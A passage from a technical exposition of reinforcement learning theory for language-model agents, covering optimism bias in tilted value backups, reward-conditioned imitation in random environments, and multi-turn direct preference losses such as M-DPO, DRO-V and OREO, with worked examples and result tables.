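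Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the tilted backup differently. He attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step, meaning "this step was optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the step's reward. He then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each action given that every step was optimal. This gives the ordinary soft value recursion when the dynamics are deterministic, but the tilted backup when they are random. Levine calls the values from the tilted backup optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when more likely outcomes are terrible.

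A short expansion gives the size of the optimism bias. Take the same next values in both formulas, and let $\delta = V - \mathbb{E}[V]$ be the surprise in the next value. Then $\mathbb{E}[\delta] = 0$, and if $\delta$ is small compared with $\beta$,

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}[V] = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] \approx \beta \log\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{2\beta^2}\right) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{2\beta}.$$

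So the bias depends on the variance in the value of the next history, which harmless paraphrases don't change. In the parcel dialogue the variance is about 0.124, and with $\beta = 1$ the approximation predicts a gap of 0.062. The exact tilted value of asking is 0.89 and the causal value is 0.82, a gap of 0.070. The model would ask 60% of the time instead of 58%, and the tilted distribution would put the chance that the neighbour has the parcel at 43% instead of 25%. This error is minor, but such errors accumulate over a long interaction because each $\tilde V$ already includes the optimism about all later replies.

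Shrinking $\beta$ worsens the optimism about chance. The tilted backup approaches the plain average as $\beta$ grows, and the value of the best outcome with nonzero probability as $\beta$ falls towards zero. If an outcome has value $v$ and probability $p$, the tilted value is at least $v - \beta \log(1/p)$, whatever the other outcomes are.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's average value is −49.5, but its tilted value at $\beta = 1$ is $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$, and replacing −100 with −1,000,000 would not visibly change that. If the agent discounts delayed rewards heavily enough,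 the tilted calculation favours the shortcut.

### A safe action and a risky one

An example with one decision shows how far the two backups can diverge. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5. The safe action is always worth 2. The risky action is worth 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

The causal values are 2 and $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The optimal policy takes the risk with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^2) \approx 0.27$. The tilted value of the safe action is also 2, because nothing about it is random. For the risky action it is

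$$\log\big(0.2\, e^5 + 0.8\, e^0\big) \approx 3.42,$$

so the tilted distribution takes the risk with probability $e^{3.42}/(e^{3.42} + e^2) \approx 0.80$. (The variance formula predicts a tilted value of 3 here, which is rough, since the possible values are several times $\beta$ apart.)

| Trajectory | Utility | Reference policy | Tilted distribution | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
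| Risky, succeeds | 5 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Risky, fails | 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Within the risky rows, the tilted distribution gives success a 97% chance. No policy could produce that column, because taking the risk succeeds only 20% of the time whatever the policy. In this example, training towards the tilted distribution leaves the model worse than it started. A model trained to copy the tilted action probabilities would average a utility of 1.20 in the real environment, compared with 1.50 for the reference policy before any training and 1.73 for the optimal policy.

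Levine's Bayesian reading shows the mistake clearly. His probabilities need rewards of zero or less, so we subtract 5 from every utility, which changes neither policy. The safe action is then "optimal" with probability $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. The risky action is "optimal" with probability of about 0.21, nearly all of it from the cases where the gamble pays off. Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives 0.80 for the risky action. This is the correct probability that the agent took the risky action given that things went superbly, but it's a bad basis for deciding what the agent should do.

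The same confusion also distorts inference from behavior to rewards. Suppose an analyst watches an agent follow the optimal policy, taking the risk 27% of the time, and knows everything except the size of the prize. With the causal model, the analyst recovers the true prize of 5, but with the tilted model, the analyst infers the prize $v$ that solves $\log(0.2\,e^{v} + 0.8) = 1$, which is about 2.26. The analyst then mistakes the agent's caution about bad odds for a lack of interest in winning. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover rewards, so this error matters there at least as much as the bad policy does.

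### Two errors with different causes

The noise bonus and the optimism bias both favour gambles, which makes it tempting to treat them as one problem. They have different causes. To see why, write $q$ for any distribution over trajectories and consider

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[u(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If $q$ is unrestricted, the maximum is the tilted distribution, by the same algebra as in the one-turn problem. The optimiser can then raise the probability of a lucky reply, subject to a divergence penalty. In the safe/risky example, it raises the chance of success from 20% to 97%. The average utility of the risky action rises from 1 to 4.87, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 1.45 gives the tilted value, 3.42. Levine describes the problem as an assumption that the agent controls the dynamics and is penalised only for departing from them.

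Now restrict $q$ to distributions that some policy can produce in the real environment. The factors $P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)$ appear in both $q$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so they cancel inside the logarithm:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}\right].$$

$F$ becomes the KL-regularised objective $J(\pi)$, which penalises only the model's turns. This objective avoids both errors, because the environment's randomness cancels and adds no bonus, and the odds of a reply are fixed and so cannot improve. Levine's repair makes the same restriction by freezing the dynamics and optimising only the policy, which recovers the causal backup.

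The noise bonus appears if the trainer holds the dynamics fixed but rewards the entropy of the whole trajectory, without the $\log P$ terms that would offset the environment's share of that entropy. For the risky action, that share is 0.50, which raises the action's value from 1 to 1.50 and its probability from 0.27 to 0.38. Under optimism, the probability is 0.80.

The two errors can also occur separately. A question with 100 equally likely answers, all of which lead to histories of equal value, gets a noise bonus of 4.6 and no optimism. A gamble that gives a reward of 20 once in a thousand tries, and otherwise nothing, has an average reward of 0.02 and a negligible noise bonus, since its entropy is about 0.008, but its tilted value is 13.1. Removing the environment's wording from an entropy term would not correct the optimism in the second case.

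Even the tilted distribution is harmless if the trainer uses it in the right way. For any policy,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{tilt}}) = \log Z(x) - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

Minimising this divergence over policies is therefore the same as maximising $J$, and in the example it gives the risky action its correct probability of 0.27. The divergence is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. Levine calls this structured variational inference, which means finding the closest match to a target within a restricted family. The match is imperfect when replies are random. In the example, the best achievable $J$ is 1.62, while $\log Z(x)$ is 2.94.

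Reversing the two arguments makes the average run over tilted trajectories instead. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{tilt}} \,\|\, p_\pi)$ is ordinary imitation, in which a trainer collects reference runs, weights each by $e^{u/\beta}$, and trains the model to predict the turns in them. The weighted data contain 97 successes for every 3 failures of the risky action, and the best imitator takes the risk with probability 0.80. It scores about 1.00 on $J$, below the untrained reference policy's 1.50. So optimism enters when a trainer uses the trajectory-level formula as the target for the model's own probabilities, for instance by equating it with a product of turn probabilities, as a direct extension of DPO would.

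*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies another shortcoming of Levine's framework, one that freezing the dynamics doesn't fix, and proposes a modification called K-learning for agents that still have to learn how their environment works.

### When the reward is only success or failure

Many agent tasks have no prize of 5 to tempt the model, only a 0/1 utility like the one Xiong and colleagues used for their mathematics agents. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ be the chance of eventual success if the model takes action $a$ and the reference policy then carries on to the end. Adding up the weights gives

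$$e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta} = 1 + \big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a).$$

The right-hand side rises with $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and depends on nothing else about the action. With 0/1 rewards, the tilt therefore ranks actions by the reference policy's chance of success after taking them. It can favor an action with a lower chance of success only if utilities are graded, so that a rare win can be worth more than a common one. This limits the optimism argument, because the worry about agents chasing rare, large rewards doesn't apply to a pass/fail benchmark.

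The tilt still has two less obvious problems. The first is that when $\beta$ is small, it keeps more probability on poor actions than the optimal policy does. Suppose two actions each end the model's part in the task, one succeeding 90% of the time and the other 20%. If the reference policy picks them equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy takes the better action 99.9% of the time, while the tilted policy takes it 82% of the time, roughly in proportion to the success rates.

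The tilt also cannot distinguish luck from skill that training could improve. Suppose one action hands the task to an outside service that works half the time, leaving the model nothing more to do. Another leads to a question that the model must answer itself, and the reference policy answers correctly 40% of the time. The tilt favors the service, 0.5 against 0.4, and chooses the question 44% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. But training can raise the model's 40% almost to certainty, whereas it can't improve the service. The causal value is 0.91 for the question and 0.50 for the service, so the optimal policy chooses the question 98% of the time. The tilted policy misses most of the available improvement, even though neither action is a long shot.

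### Imitating runs that went well

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero under a 0/1 reward, the tilted distribution approaches the reference policy's distribution with the failed runs removed. Training on the remaining runs means imitating the successful ones. A family of methods deliberately does something similar. A Decision Transformer, for example, is a network trained on recorded runs to predict the next action from the current history and the total reward that the run went on to collect. At deployment, the user specifies a high total reward and the network produces the actions that tended to accompany it.

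Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed why this fails when the environment is random. Their smallest test has three actions, which the data-collecting policy chose equally often. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average rewards. Among recorded runs with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third came from a gamble that averages −2.5 but sometimes gives 1. A network that imitates those runs gambles a third of the time and averages $\tfrac23 \times 1 - \tfrac13 \times 2.5 \approx -0.17$, although the safe action would give the requested reward of 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the network already matches the filtered runs exactly, and the filter has removed the runs in which the same gamble lost.

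The result is worse in the safe/risky example. Every run with a utility of 5 took the risky action, so a model that imitates only those runs always takes it and averages a utility of 1, half that of the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also prove when such conditioning is safe. Suppose the network has learned exactly, from unlimited data, the actions that go with some statistic of a run, such as its total reward. It can reliably achieve a requested value of the statistic if and only if knowing that value would not change the probabilities of the environment's transitions, given the actions. Total reward fails this test whenever luck contributes to it. For example, learning that a risky run scored 5 raises the probability that its gamble succeeded from 0.2 to 1. "Took the safe action" passes because it carries no information about how any gamble turned out. In a deterministic environment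 every statistic passes, and an action sequence that worked once will work again. Paster and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks of the time, simulated locomotion and Atari games, were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. They list conversation among the realistic tasks that are not deterministic.

To address this, ESPER replaces each run's own reward with an average over similar runs. It first sorts the runs into clusters. It trains one network to predict the next state from the cluster label, and trains the clustering to make the label useless for that prediction but useful for predicting actions. The labels then describe what the agent did and contain little information about how lucky it was. ESPER then averages the reward within each cluster and trains a network to predict actions from the history and this average. In the safe/risky example, the clusters would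 be "safe" and "risky" with averages of 2 and 1, so a request for 2 would produce the safe action.

The comparison below shows each method's best performance on three random tasks, over three training runs. The highest achievable average is 1.0. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard method that estimates the expected value of actions from recorded data.

| Task | Conditioning on total reward | CQL | ESPER |
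|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling row is the cleanest evidence because the task consists only of a choice between luck and a sure thing, and both methods that average over outcomes solve it. In Connect Four, however, CQL did worse than naive conditioning, even though it is supposed to average over chance. Having the right target evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it well from recorded games.

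ESPER also needs comparable runs to average over. In a board game, thousands of runs pass through comparable positions, but a training set for a language model may hold only a handful of conversations per prompt, each worded differently. If a cluster contains a single run, its average is just that run's reward, and the effect of luck is not averaged out.

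## The log-ratio reward and the term that random replies leave behind

ESPER averages out the effect of luck before it trains a policy, but DPO does not. DPO takes a preference between two finished runs and trains the policy so that the difference between their log-ratio rewards fits that preference. This is sound if each run's log-ratio reward equals its utility, up to a constant that both runs share. This equality is exact when the model writes every token.

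### When the model writes every token

The proof by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the token-level soft Q, which adds up a token's reward, the reference term and the value of the next state. The optimal policy satisfies $\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = Q_{\mathrm{tok}}(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$. Substituting the formula for $Q_{\mathrm{tok}}$ and moving the reference term to the left gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

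The left side is the log-ratio reward of one token. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in soft value. In the sum over an answer of $T$ tokens, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

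Sums that collapse like this are called telescoping sums. The starting value $V(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two answers as $Z(x)$ did in the one-turn derivation, and the DPO loss follows.

The token-by-token version also distributes a single judgment of the answer across its tokens. To illustrate this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratio rewards changed mostly at the altered words. The paper gives only a few such examples, as qualitative evidence.

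Rafailov and colleagues then suggest that DPO on complete trajectories could teach a web-browsing agent to explore optimally. Their proof doesn't support this claim for a live website, because it assumes that each action leads to only one possible next state. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also defines the next state as a fixed function of the current state and action when it extends DPO to decision processes.

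### When replies come between the turns

With whole turns as actions, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_h).$$

At the last turn, $Q$ is the utility. Before that, it is the average of $V(s_{h+1})$ over the possible replies. Summing over the turns, adding and subtracting each $V(s_{h+1})$, and solving for the utility gives the identity of Xiong and colleagues:

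$$u(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}}_{\text{log-ratio reward}} + \underbrace{V(s_1)}_{\text{starting value}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big( V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big] \Big)}_{\text{environment residual } C(\tau)}.$$

The starting value cancels between two runs from the same prompt, but the residual does not, because the random user replies and tool outputs may have been more favorable in one run than in the other. Two of the paper's intermediate equations omit the $\beta$ in front of the log-ratio, but the final formula includes it.

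The numbers from the parcel dialogue show how the terms add up under the optimal policy, with $\beta = 1$.

| Run | Log-ratio reward | Starting value | Residual | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, the neighbour has it, close the case | 0.15 + 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Ask, nobody has it, send a replacement | 0.15 + 0.38 | 0.67 | −0.20 | 1 |
| Send a replacement immediately | −0.17 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |

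The utilities of the first two runs differ by 1, so a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the first run 73% of the time. When the policy is exactly optimal, their log-ratio rewards differ by only 0.19, so DPO's formula predicts 55%. The optimal policy therefore fits the judge's preferences poorly, and minimizing the DPO loss moves the policy away from it.

No policy can fully remove the term that random replies leave behind. The log-ratio for a turn depends only on the history and the turn itself, which are both fixed before the reply arrives, so it can reflect how good the turn was on average but not how favorable the reply happened to be.

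Xiong and colleagues also bound the size of the residual. Write $\sigma_h^2$ for the variance in the value of the next history after turn $h$. Then, with probability at least 0.9,

$$|C(\tau)| \le 4 \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{H-1}^2}.$$

The paper gives no proof beyond "some simple math". If the variances are averages over runs, the bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, because surprises at different turns are uncorrelated and so their variances add. The inequality would also allow 3.2 in place of 4.

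In the safe/risky example, suppose the model observes the result of the gamble and then has only one thing left to write. The risky action has a soft Q of 1, so a success worth 5 leaves a residual of +4 and a failure worth 0 leaves −1. The residual's variance is $0.2 \times 16 + 0.8 \times 1 = 4$, and the bound is 8, twice the largest residual that can occur. The log-ratio reward is −0.62 whether the gamble succeeds or fails. Adding 1.62 and the residual recovers the actual reward, with $-0.62 + 1.62 + 4 = 5$ for success and $-0.62 + 1.62 - 1 = 0$ for failure.

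The residual averages to zero over the environment's draws, here $0.2 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0$. More data still doesn't make it harmless, because DPO passes each utility gap through the logistic function before averaging, and the average of a curved function's values generally differs from its value at the average input.

### Cancelling probabilities and masking tokens

The trained policy and the reference policy act in the same environment, so the factors $P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)$ cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, as they did in the KL divergence between trajectories. This makes it possible to put trajectory probabilities straight into the one-turn DPO loss without knowing $P$, but Xiong and colleagues show that the resulting loss doesn't always lead to the optimal policy. The cancellation removes the probability of the lucky reply from the log-ratio reward, but the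 reply's value remains in the utility, which the judge's verdict depends on.

Masking solves a separate problem in the software. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a transcript, including those the interpreter or the customer wrote. For those tokens, the probability is the model's forecast of the observation, which generally differs from $P$. The forecasts of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ diverge as training proceeds, so they don't cancel. Without a mask, the loss rewards the model for predicting the observations in winning runs and penalises it for predicting those in losing runs. Xiong and colleagues exclude every token in a user turn from the loss by labelling it −100, so only the model's own tokens contribute to the log-ratio, as the formula requires.

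A masked reply still affects training through the verdict and through the history that the model reads before its next turn, so credit can be misplaced. Suppose the customer in one run happens to give a helpful reply, the model adds an ordinary closing line, and the run beats another in which the customer's reply was less helpful. If the model opened both runs with the same question, the log-ratios of those first turns are equal and cancel. The loss then depends only on the closing lines, so training makes the winner's closing line more probable. Many runs through the same history would limit the damage, because the probabilities of all possible closing lines must add up to one, but in free conversation most histories occur only once.

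### Preference training with a code interpreter

Xiong and colleagues avoid the residual by choosing a setting where it is zero, since the code that their mathematics agents write usually determines the interpreter's output. The resulting loss, M-DPO, is the DPO loss with masked sums over turns:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^w \mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h^w \mid s_h^w)} - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^l \mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h^l \mid s_h^l)}\right).$$

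(The paper prints the winning and losing sums in the opposite order, which must be a slip, since minimising the printed version would favour the losing runs.) The loss is the same as the shortcut, and the paper stresses that it is valid only when transitions are deterministic.

M-KTO makes the same change to KTO, a method that learns from single runs marked good or bad rather than from pairs. M-KTO compares a run's summed log-ratio with a baseline, which is the current policy's average total divergence from the reference. Training pushes good runs above the baseline and bad runs below it.

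The experiments began with supervised fine-tuning on up to 510,000 worked solutions. The researchers then split 60,000 new prompts into three sets, one for each iteration of preference training. For each prompt they sampled 30 runs of at most six rounds, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one, and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Some models had memorised answers, so the researchers discarded correct runs in which the model gave its answer right after the interpreter reported a bug. They then paired a random correct run with a random incorrect one, which yielded 15,000 to 20,000 training examples per iteration.

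The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and then on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. In the unmasked version, interpreter messages counted as if the model had written them.

| Model | Before preference training | Unmasked DPO | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
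| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beats the unmasked version in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about one point, so some of the gaps are weak evidence individually, but their consistency is convincing. Xiong and colleagues think the unmasked version does worse because it learns to predict interpreter messages, and they describe a case in which badly written code produced a long, garbled output. Even without the mask, DPO improved on every starting model.

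Other design choices mattered at least as much as masking. The best Gemma-1.1 result came from replacing the reference policy with the latest model at each iteration. Keeping the original reference gave only 79.9% and 48.0%. Updating the reference lets the model drift arbitrarily far from its starting point over several iterations, so the best run in effect maximised accuracy without the original KL penalty. The identity still applies within each iteration, with that iteration's reference policy.

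The remaining ablations, all on Gemma-1.1, mostly concern the variety of the training data:

| Change to the M-DPO recipe | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\beta = 0.1$, 30 runs per prompt, mixed sampling) | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| 12 runs per prompt | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 runs per prompt | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| All runs from the current model | 83.1 | 49.5 |
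| Extra term that raises the winner's probability | 81.7 | 49.5 |

A very small $\beta$ gave the largest gain in the first iteration, but the model then produced less varied runs for later iterations to learn from. With six runs per prompt, only 60% of prompts were usable in the first iteration, compared with 92.5% with thirty. The extra term for the winner's probability helped only when the starting model had barely learned to use the interpreter. Beyond 16 attempts per problem, models with and without preference training solved about the same share, so the training mainly made the model more likely to find a solution on the first try.

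These results date from 2024 and cover models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They support masking and iterative training, but they can't show what M-DPO does with random replies. Some later work has returned to reinforcement learning on fresh runs. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples a group of runs, scores each against the others and gives every turn in a run the same score. A lucky reply therefore raises the score of every turn in its run. If the score is the reward minus the group's average, this luck averages out over many runs. That is less certain when the score is also divided by the group's standard deviation, a common variant, because a rare large reward then counts for less.

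### The error can go either way

Fitting the M-DPO loss to comparisons gives a different answer from the tilted trajectory distribution, even though the loss looks like a direct application of it. The tilted distribution always overvalues gambles, while the fitted answer can be too cautious. The following illustrative calculation does not come from Xiong and colleagues.

Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The risky action's average is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy prefers it with log-odds of 1.2. Now let a Bradley-Terry judge compare finished runs by their actual utilities. Assume that the reference policy picks each action half the time, the runs are independent, the data are unlimited and the policy can represent any probability. Pairs in which both runs took the same action have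 equal log-ratio rewards, so they provide no training signal. In the mixed pairs, the risky run wins with probability

$$0.2\,\sigma(10) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.200 + 0.215 = 0.415.$$

The loss is smallest when the policy's predicted win rate matches this figure, which means the log-odds of the risky action are

$$\log \frac{0.415}{0.585} \approx -0.34.$$

The model takes the better action 41.5% of the time, compared with 77% for the optimal policy. Its average utility is 0.50, below the untrained reference policy's 0.60. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 worsens performance, because the log-odds become −3.4 and the model takes the risky action only about 3% of the time.

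This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat at large gaps. A run that beats the safe action by 10 wins almost every comparison, but so would a run that beats it by 5. DPO therefore learns mostly how often the gamble wins and very little about how much it wins by. The tilted distribution has the opposite error. Its exponential weight lets the rare win by 10 dominate, so it gives the gamble a probability of more than 99.9%.

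Changing the sign of every utility reverses the error. If the risky action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, its average is −1.2, but the fitted log-odds are +0.34. The model therefore chooses the risky action 58% of the time, when it should do so only 23% of the time. This case seems more worrying in practice, because a tool call that usually saves a little work but occasionally destroys a customer's data would win most comparisons with the careful alternative.

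In the original safe/risky example, where the values are 2 and then 5 or 0, the same calculation gives −0.92 instead of the correct −1. The model takes the risk 29% of the time instead of 27%, so a residual of +4 or −1 has almost no effect in that case. The error depends on the size of the residual, but also on how skewed the outcomes are and how close the two average values are.

For tasks that only pass or fail, the loss at least ranks the actions correctly when nothing but chance follows them. Suppose each pair has one random success and one random failure, as in the mathematics data, and two actions succeed with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. Among pairs that contain one run of each action, A is the winner with log-odds

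$$\log \frac{p_A}{1 - p_A} - \log \frac{p_B}{1 - p_B},$$

which is positive exactly when A succeeds more often. The amount by which the policy favours A can still be wrong.

### Correcting the loss with a learned value

Xiong and colleagues propose a correction for random replies but leave it for future work. A trainer would first fit a value network, a second model that estimates soft values using the recursion. The trainer would then use it to estimate each run's residual, $\hat C(\tau)$, and add the difference between the two estimates to the loss as a margin. With $G_\theta(\tau)$ for the log-ratio reward of a run, the corrected loss is

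$$-\log \sigma\Big(G_\theta(\tau^w) - G_\theta(\tau^l) + \hat C(\tau^w) - \hat C(\tau^l)\Big).$$

In the 10/−1 example, the exact residual is 8.8 after a success and −2.2 after a failure. The margin accounts for the part of each verdict that is due to luck. At the correct log-odds of 1.2, the predicted win rates for the two kinds of mixed pair are therefore $\sigma(10)$ and $\sigma(-1)$. These match the judge's actual win rates, so the loss is minimized at 1.2.

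But the correction depends entirely on the value network. Suppose the network estimates the risky action's value as $q$ instead of 1.2. The estimated residuals are then $10 - q$ and $-1 - q$, and the minimum moves to log-odds of $q$. In this example the policy copies the network's estimate, which one could have converted into a policy without any preference loss. Xiong and colleagues concede that this change blurs the distinction between direct methods and ordinary reinforcement learning. That seems an understatement, since DPO's main attraction was that it needed no value network.

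To estimate the residual, the network also has to learn the average value over all possible replies, but a recorded conversation contains only one. A trainer can resample replies from a saved state, or hope that the network generalises from similar conversations. Selecting runs by outcome would bias the estimate in either case. If the trainer kept equal numbers of successes and failures of the risky action, the network would learn a value of 4.5, and the policy would be trained on that incorrect value.

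There does not appear to be a published system from 2025 or 2026 that adds an estimated residual to a direct preference loss in this way. The closest methods change other parts of the loss:

- *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) takes its margins from a reward model's scores for the two answers. Such a margin measures how much better one answer is, and doesn't separate the contribution of chance.
- *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) gives turns different weights, so that a failed run lowers the reward mainly for the turns that caused the failure. Better weights could reduce misplaced credit, but a weight on a log-ratio can't subtract the value of a lucky reply.
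- *RTPO* (2026) is a reinforcement learning method that branches several runs from one saved history and compares their results. The shared history removes differences in earlier luck. Each branch still gets its own replies afterwards, so the estimate for a single turn remains noisy.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for random, unknown environments, but for a different algorithm. It fits one model of the utility and another of the environment's replies, then uses the recursion to compute the optimal policy from both. This averages over replies correctly, and under standard assumptions the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of training rounds. The experiments use M-DPO and M-KTO, so the guarantee doesn't cover the losses that produced the published gains.

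### Squared error instead of comparisons

For the value network, Xiong and colleagues point to a method by Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. The method, DRO-V, learns from single answers with a numerical score, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It trains a policy and a value function together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(u(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

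Here $V(x)$ takes the place of $\beta \log Z(x)$, which DPO cancels by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and its soft value are the only minimum, provided the data can contain every answer the reference policy could give. They tested DRO-V on single-turn data with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it clearly outperformed KTO.

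In DRO-V, subtracting the value function $V$ from the reward affects the average update as well as reducing noise, so a wrong $V$ can bias the policy. This happens because the answers come from an older policy. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the current policy produces the answers, so subtracting any function of the prompt from the reward leaves the average update unchanged.

When the utility is random, minimising squared error fits its average, a property that Richemond and colleagues didn't need for their single-turn setting. In the 10/−1 example, under the same assumptions of unlimited data and a flexible policy, $V(x)$ plus the log-ratio reward becomes 0 for the safe action and 1.2 for the risky one. The log-odds are therefore 1.2 instead of DPO's −0.34, without any estimate of the residual. This method needs numerical utilities, which a dataset of bare preferences doesn't contain.

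*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao et al., 2024) extends this kind of loss to every step of a run. Its method, OREO, trains a value network to predict, from each state, the final reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the remaining log-ratios. It also trains the policy so that its log-ratio at the current step accounts for the remaining gap. With OREO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH. OREO also beat DPO, KTO and training on successful runs alone in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the agent issues commands such as "go to desk 1".

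The paper models the next state as a fixed function even in ALFWorld, where the environment returns an observation after each command. If the history doesn't reveal what is on a desk, the observation is random in the same sense as a reply that depends on a customer's hidden goal. The paper's consistency equation then holds only on average over observations.

OREO's losses still seem to target the optimal policy. If the policy and soft values are optimal and the replies are random, the remaining prediction errors are environment residuals. These average to zero given the current history and turn, so the average gradient is zero for both the value network and the policy. This argument ignores a small extra KL term in OREO's loss and assumes that nobody has selected the runs by outcome. It also doesn't show that training on limited data would reach the optimal policy.

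When OREO updates the log-ratio at one step, it holds the later log-ratios constant, which Wang and colleagues chose to do to keep gradients on the same scale. Their paper also describes a response-level variant that fits all the log-ratios in a run to a single target. There, the log-ratios at later turns can fit some of the variation caused by a random reply, because the histories at those turns already contain it. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) also fits estimated values instead of preferences, and it outperformed DPO even when it scored only whole responses. But its experiments involve chains of reasoning that the model writes alone, without random replies from users or tools.

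## Direct preference losses built for multi-turn agents

M-DPO gives every turn in a run the same weight, and it is valid only when transitions are deterministic. Other researchers have built direct losses for agents that shop online, run simulated experiments or negotiate, with different justifications. Some of these justifications fail when replies are random, and one fails even when they are deterministic.

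### ETO treats a whole run as one answer

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). ETO first trains an agent to imitate expert runs. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and ETO pairs each attempt with the expert's run, with the higher-scoring run as the winner. It trains the agent on these pairs with DPO, and the improved agent can attempt the tasks again.

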